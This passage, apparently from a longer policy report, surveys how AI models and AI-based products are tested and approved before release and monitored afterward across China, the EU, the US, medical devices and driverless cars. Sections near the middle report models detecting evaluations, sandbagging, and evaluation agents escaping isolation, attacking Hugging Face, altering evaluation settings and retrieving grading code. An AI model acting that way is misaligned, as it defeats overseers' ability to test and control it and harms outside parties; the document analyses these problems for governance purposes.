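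Finally, the testers write their report. The developer checks it for errors and trade secrets, fixes the problems it can, and decides whether to release the model. The developer usually publishes a summary in the *system card*, a document released with the model. If the developer kept training the model during those three weeks, the report describes an earlier version than the one released.

### China's pass marks

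China is unusual in setting numerical pass marks. A company must register a generative AI service with China's internet regulator if the service is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. The technical document TC260-003 set out the tests in February 2024. A national standard with largely the same thresholds, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The risks include undermining "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. The company then tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it should answer.

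The limit on refusals is a good idea because without it, a model that refused everything would pass. But the samples are so small that a model that refuses only 93% of forbidden questions would still pass that part about one time in ten. The company also writes the questions and may run the test itself, so it can train the model to do well on those questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials put their own questions to models before registration, which makes it harder to pass this way.

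These tests measure how reliably a company controls its model's replies to ordinary users, but not what the model could do for an expert attacker. TC260-003 tells developers to watch for long-term risks such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but sets no test for them.

### Europe's model reports

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

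Under the code, the developer first writes a framework for judging whether a risk is acceptable. For each new model, it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The developer sends the results to the European Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Independent evaluators should take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

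The developer chooses the risk threshold and decides whether the model meets it, just as the maker of a high-risk AI system does with accuracy. The AI Office doesn't approve the release, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

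*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. Otherwise, the Commission's power to withdraw a model would depend largely on evidence from the model's developer.

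### State laws and government testers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. The laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The think tank considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

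California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part in it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours.

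These laws do more for accountability than for safety. They require a company to publish its promises, and California can fine a company that breaks them. But a company can keep its promises and still have a weak framework. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the stricter duties begin.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), run their own tests on models by agreement with developers. Neither can block a release, but they can try attacks that a company's own staff did not think of.

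| Place | What a developer must do before release | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pass the question tests and register the service | The company or a firm it hires, then officials | The internet regulator |
| European Union | Assess severe risks and report to the AI Office | The company, usually with outside evaluators | The Commission, by restricting or withdrawing the model |
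| California | Publish a framework and a report on the model | The company | Nobody under SB 53 |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to these models | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The institute has no such power |
| United States (federal) | Nothing, according to the text of the 2026 order | Security agencies and CAISI, by agreement | Disputed |

### What the White House requires

The White House does not formally require anything before a model's release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can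 help choose those partners. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers would apparently not qualify.

The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. The president probably lacked the power to impose either. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the order invokes no statute that would allow them, and that without one the administration would need a new law. A policy discussion hosted by Lawfare reached the same view of the executive's powers. Even a new law might face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting the open release of a model, or online access to it, would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. American courts rarely accept such bans.

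Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. By some reports, Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days. The Atlantic Council considers export controls a poor fit, because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, and the government had published no criteria for taking a whole service offline.

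OpenAI followed on 26 June, limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. It said that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics say this amounts to licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes that argument, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. The White House disagrees. An official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That accurately describes the order,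 but a company that had just seen a rival lose its main product within hours would hesitate to refuse a request.

The secrecy is a bigger problem for verification than the lack of a statute. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished its detailed framework in August but had not published it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). So when a model is released after review, outsiders can't tell which tests it passed.

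The government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the AI review framework, so they know less about it than the developers who were included (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House's vetting plan exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), which spares small developers a costly review. But anyone who downloads an open model can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies, so capability tests before release matter more for these models than for closed models of equal ability.

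### The 31 December deadline

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility that Congress might later turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

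The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the six companies agreed to then. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee.

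The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. The audits have no deadline. The "key areas" that the controls must monitor also lack a full definition, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting. An auditor might confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing a model, which would resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That would still be of some use, because an outsider who reads the internal incident reports could notice a problem the company had not disclosed.

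### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
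| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, since every advanced model needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, who can't release an advanced model until the regulator approves it. That gives the developer a reason to supply good evidence quickly, but a slow or underfunded regulator could delay harmless models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and has no binding standards, so a company may struggle to predict when the government will act, which was one of the complaints about the Fable 5 order.

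SAFE goes furthest of the three bills. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other requirements would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues, who prefer SAFE, see this delay as its biggest problem.

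Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. The September version would have given developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block some models, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who should run the tests.

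### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, correct or not, that someone is testing it. It now affects most behavioural tests of at least one leading model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

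A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour. The zero-failure bound would normally put the misbehaviour rate below 0.3%. But if the model behaved well in 960 scenarios only because it suspected a test, just the other 40 provide evidence about its natural behaviour, and the bound rises to about 7%. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere between the two, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. However, the 40 remaining scenarios aren't a random sample, and the model may have had suspicions in some of them that it didn't write down.

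Testers have several partial remedies for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can make scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They can also find the patterns of activity inside the model that accompany suspicion and suppress them. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose somewhat in certain tests, which suggests that the model's good conduct had depended partly on its suspicion. But suppressing these patterns can also change the model in other ways.

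Capability tests can also be undermined by *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. This is encouraging, but testers need good examples of the task, which they may not have for the most dangerous tasks. They also need permission to retrain the model, which ordinary access doesn't include.

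*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluations may come to measure how a model presents itself to testers. It also cites METR, an independent evaluator, for the view that testing capabilities before deployment is no longer enough on its own to hold developers accountable. Bad results are still informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test gives testers more reason to worry, unless it was treating the scenario as a harmless exercise.

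### A test that did harm

Testing can itself hurt people outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

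The incident also made the evaluation's results less reliable. Tests of 1,200 agents that share what they have learned provide far less evidence than 1,200 independent attempts. In OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), five agents later ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Testers can't rely on a score if the system being tested was able to change the scoring.

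California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If the court agrees, developers may have to treat an evaluation as a hazardous operation, with its own risk assessment and someone who can stop it.

Most of the rules above concern public release, but this harm occurred before release. After a series of such failures, the legal research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use unreleased models internally. SAFE would require tests before internal use, but someone still has to run the first test without knowing how dangerous the model is. Testers can start with weak tools and no network connection, then add stronger tools and more access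 as results come in. These limits conflict with the best remedy for evaluation awareness, which is to make tests resemble real work, because a more realistic test may let the model reach more real systems.

### Whether independent bodies should certify models

Buyers can't easily tell a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot the bad cars distrust them all, so sellers can't charge more for good ones. Publishing weaknesses voluntarily doesn't solve the problem, because a company's rivals and people who may sue it can also use the information. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess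 the risks as good. A certificate from an independent body would give such investors some evidence about those risks.

In September, 20 public-interest groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

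Developers have good reasons to limit access. A certifier would need the unfiltered model and perhaps details of its training, and a leak could help criminals or competitors. If sharing is voluntary, companies may share less once what they share can be used against them. The Atlantic Council warns that this could happen if disclosures to CAISI can trigger an order against a model. A legal duty to give access would stop companies from choosing whether to share, but they could still choose what to record.

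Expertise in testing AI models is scarce, and much of it is inside the companies whose models need testing. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. One answer is to divide the work. An aide to Senator Maria Cantwell's committee suggested that tests related to biological or nuclear weapons need national security experts, while third-party testers may be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). This division makes sense because much of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons test is secret, while outside researchers have done a lot of the work on deception.

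Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Under the September accord, each company hires its own auditor, as a manufacturer hires a notified body. Government testing avoids that problem, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and judges which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

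Those centres are independent of AI companies but not of the government. Under this proposal, the Defense Department would choose them, and it has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since it labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March. Anthropic might reasonably doubt an unfavourable assessment from a centre that depends on the department for funding. Paying assessors from a levy on all developers, and having a body outside the department assign them, would reduce both conflicts of interest.

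Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to rest on real outcomes, including evidence that a system does good. Those outcomes don't exist until people have used the model, so this kind of certificate can't be used to decide whether to release it. A certificate issued before release could make narrower claims. For example, it could state who tested the model, that they had the unfiltered version for three weeks, which tests they ran, what they found, and that the company released the same version they tested. Another laboratory with the same access could check each of these claims, but it couldn't check a general claim that the model is safe.

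## Approving systems that change after approval

When a regulator approves an AI system, the evidence covers one version in one setting, and both soon change. The company behind a driverless shuttle may install new software every month, and a supplier may replace the language model inside a recruitment product. Freezing the software prevents these updates but not distribution shift, where the system's inputs come to differ from those it was tested on. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, a city moves a bus stop, or applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots.

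Requiring a new approval for every update would be slow and sometimes dangerous. The FDA took nearly five months to clear the Transpara mammogram reader in 2018. If a company had to wait that long to correct a serious fault, patients would be exposed to it in the meantime. Regulators have instead tried approving some changes in advance, granting permission in stages, and making approval depend on monitoring.

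### Changes approved in advance

When a company first applies to sell a device, it can ask the FDA to authorise future updates by including a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new marketing application.

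Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays, and the FDA has cleared it for two makes of X-ray machine. The plan might contain these terms:

| Part of the plan | What the company and the FDA agree |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | The company may retrain the model to read X-rays from two more named makes of machine |
| Test | The new version reads 2,000 unused X-rays, 400 of them showing a collapsed lung, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 85% |
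| If the test fails | Hospitals keep the old version |
| What needs a new FDA review | Use on children, detection of other diseases, or advice that a doctor need not look at the X-ray |

The retrained model finds 364 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 91%, with a confidence interval of 88% to 93%, so it passes. But only 50 of the 400 cases came from the new machines, which were the reason for the update. The model finds 42 of those 50, or 84%, with an interval of 71% to 92%, so it could be missing more than a quarter of collapsed lungs on the new machines. A careful reviewer would have required a separate pass mark for each make. The company also needs fresh X-rays for each attempt, or it could keep retraining until a version passed by chance on the same 2,000.

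The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the company did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or that alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the company specified in advance in its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

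The two rules differ mainly in who accepts the list of planned changes. FDA reviewers can reject a vague entry or demand a harder test. A company that makes CV-ranking software assesses itself, so it writes the list, chooses the test and grades the result. It therefore has a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. It may also miss a change if its supplier updates the language model without notice.

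Vehicle regulators may move further away from reviewing individual updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that regulators applying the UN rules assess how a manufacturer manages its AI, including data, testing and change control, which would avoid re-approving model updates. Manufacturers could then fix faults quickly. However, a good management process, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would not show that a particular update was safe.

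### Permission in stages

California makes companies test their vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for deployment, as Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports. For an ordinary driverless car, the stages are:

| Stage | Evidence the company collects | What it can then apply for |
|---|---|---|
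| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles in autonomous mode | Driverless testing |
| Driverless testing | Another 50,000 miles, with records of collisions, braking events and stranded vehicles | Deployment, with a safety case |
| Deployment | At least 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case | A larger area, new types of road or much higher speeds |

Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles at each testing stage, and also for an expansion.

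The mileage requirement cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. If a car drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, its true injury rate could still be as high as 6,000 per 100 million miles under the zero-failure bound, about 78 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The miles can expose gross faults, such as cars that often block traffic, and engineers can compare real events from those miles with their simulations. For rarer dangers, the state has to rely on the safety case.

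California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists the changes that require an amended permit, including new areas, road types, vehicle models and operating hours, and top-speed increases of more than 15 miles an hour. New driving software is not on the list, so a company could replace the model that does the driving without a new application, unless doing so also involved a listed change.

Cruise had already reached the deployment stage when its car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The stages did not prevent that accident, but they gave the state a permit to suspend. Two months earlier, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise had agreed. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can impose such a limit itself. It can also restrict where and when a company's cars operate, or require a person in the vehicle,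 until the company shows that it has dealt with the problem. These powers are useful because an authority that can only suspend a whole service may hesitate to act on a moderate danger.

Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

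The AI Act also provides for an optional early stage, the *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment, which is still required. If the company follows the agreed plan and guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm. According to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), every member state should have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

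A company can also test an Annex III system, such as recruitment software, in real conditions outside a sandbox. An authority must approve the test plan, and the people involved must generally give informed consent. The test can last six months and can be extended once, for six more. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so an employer could not let a trial version permanently reject applicants.

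Evidence on whether sandboxes make AI safer is scarce. Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, and its AI agency later published practical guides based on it. Those guides may help other companies comply, but they do not measure how often the systems failed. Finance offers better evidence. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, found that firms that entered Britain's financial sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention, but the extra capital does not show that customers were safer.

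### Approval that depends on monitoring

The new UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles after approval and to report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulation 185 is not in force yet, so no manufacturer has reported under it.

Regulators and industry are still working out what a manufacturer has to report. When an automated vehicle can't continue, it should reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop. SAE, an engineering association, argued in April that the regulation requires a report if the vehicle fails to do this, but not if it succeeds and stops somewhere unsafe (GlobalAutoRegs). On that reading, this requirement would not cover a shuttle that stopped on a level crossing. In July the drafters removed wording about the choice of stopping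 place from the guidance and postponed work on stops that contribute to a collision.

Another July proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would delete a reference to reduced safety margins from the explanation of reportable performance problems. Narrowing the list could help, because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But crash counts can't replace reports of shrinking safety margins, which warn officials before anybody is hurt.

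The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a *post-market monitoring* plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use the system must tell the maker about risks and serious incidents. A *serious incident* is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The maker normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. These duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows how well companies will comply.

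A rise in ordinary errors may never produce an incident that anyone recognises as serious, so somebody has to compare the system's answers with the correct ones to detect the increase.

### How long it takes to notice a doubled error rate

Suppose the X-ray software gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and a change in the hospital's equipment raises this to 2%. If the hospital checks 1,000 results against a definitive diagnosis, it would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one, but chance can easily move either number by four or five. If it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and catch the doubling about 85% of the time.

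If the hospital takes 200 X-rays a week and can check every reading against a confirmed diagnosis, it needs five weeks to collect 1,000 results. Usually it can check far fewer. If only one patient in ten has a CT scan that settles the question, the hospital needs 50 weeks, by which time the software has read 10,000 X-rays and made about 200 errors instead of 100. Even then, the sample will contain too few of the cases the software missed, because doctors are more likely to scan patients it has flagged.

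Fifty such hospitals could pool their results and have 1,000 in a week. Pooling works well if an update has affected them all. If the cause is a new machine at one hospital, the pooled error rate rises only from 1% to 1.02%, which is too small a change to notice. Rarer errors take longer to detect, since detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 100,000 checked results.

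For some systems, no one ever learns whether certain decisions were right. An employer sees how well the people it hires do their jobs, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. If its hiring software starts rejecting twice as many good applicants, the employer's records may look normal for years. It could interview 20 randomly chosen rejected applicants a week, which would give it 1,000 results in 50 weeks, but an interview only provides another opinion about who would have been good at the job. Monitoring the CVs takes less work and can show that this year's applications differ from last year's, but not whether the software is making more mistakes.

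Successful treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may count the alert as a false alarm.

### How complete the reports are

Hospitals and manufacturers already report adverse events involving medical devices to the FDA. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, and that another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell. An official could not reliably count the AI's failures from these reports or calculate a failure rate.

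*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the same FDA database for about 950 AI devices and concluded that it was inadequate for assessing their safety. The reporting system is much better suited to a pump that stops or a wire that breaks than to software that has become slightly worse for one group of patients, because no single case of that decline looks like a malfunction. Neither study could count unreported events, so the true gap is probably larger.

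Vehicle crashes are easier to recognise, and American rules for reporting them are stricter. Companies have five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle has to be towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. They report many lesser crashes monthly. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) estimates that these rules will cover about 5,425 crashes a year, 2,810 of them under the five-day rule.

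The duty to report a crash begins only when the company receives notice of it, which may never happen. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted some reports months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection.

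NHTSA has also stopped requiring companies to report that they had no crashes in a month. This saves paperwork, but officials can no longer tell from a company's filings whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. By contrast, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces wider collision reporting and a requirement for data on miles travelled, which officials need to calculate crash rates.

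### Whether the public should bear the risk

Critics object that approval based on monitoring makes the public test subjects. People in a drug trial agree to take part, and an independent board can stop the trial if the drug seems to be harming them. A pedestrian near a driverless car has not agreed to be part of a test and may never ride in one. The company also earns money from the service while it is still finding out what is wrong with it.

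Supporters reply that some failures appear only in use. Few testers would have imagined the chain of events in the Cruise collision. Waiting can also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled different dates for introducing driverless cars in the United States in *The Enemy of Good*. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

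The argument from lives saved depends on knowing that the cars are already safer than human drivers, but no practical amount of testing before release can show that they cause fewer deaths. The argument from unforeseeable failures is stronger, but it does not apply to failures that a company could have looked for. Driving past a stopped school bus is a well-known danger to children, so testing should have covered it before Austin's schools reported it. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, takes a sensible middle position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling the UN rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

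Regulators can also reduce the harm by limiting how many people a system reaches at first. For example, a hidden fault in the shuttle's software might injure someone once in 100,000 trips and take the company 30 days to fix. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each making 20 trips a day, would take 50 days on average to cause the first injury. If it kept running during the repair, it would cause about 0.6 more. A fleet of 5,000 would cause its first injury after about a day, and then 30 more before the fix was ready. Starting with the small fleet delays the discovery by seven weeks but prevents about 29 injuries.

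A regulator could prevent most of those injuries in the large fleet by halting the shuttles after the first one, but only if it learned of that injury quickly. If the company took the full five days that NHTSA allows to report it, the shuttles would injure about five more people before the report arrived.
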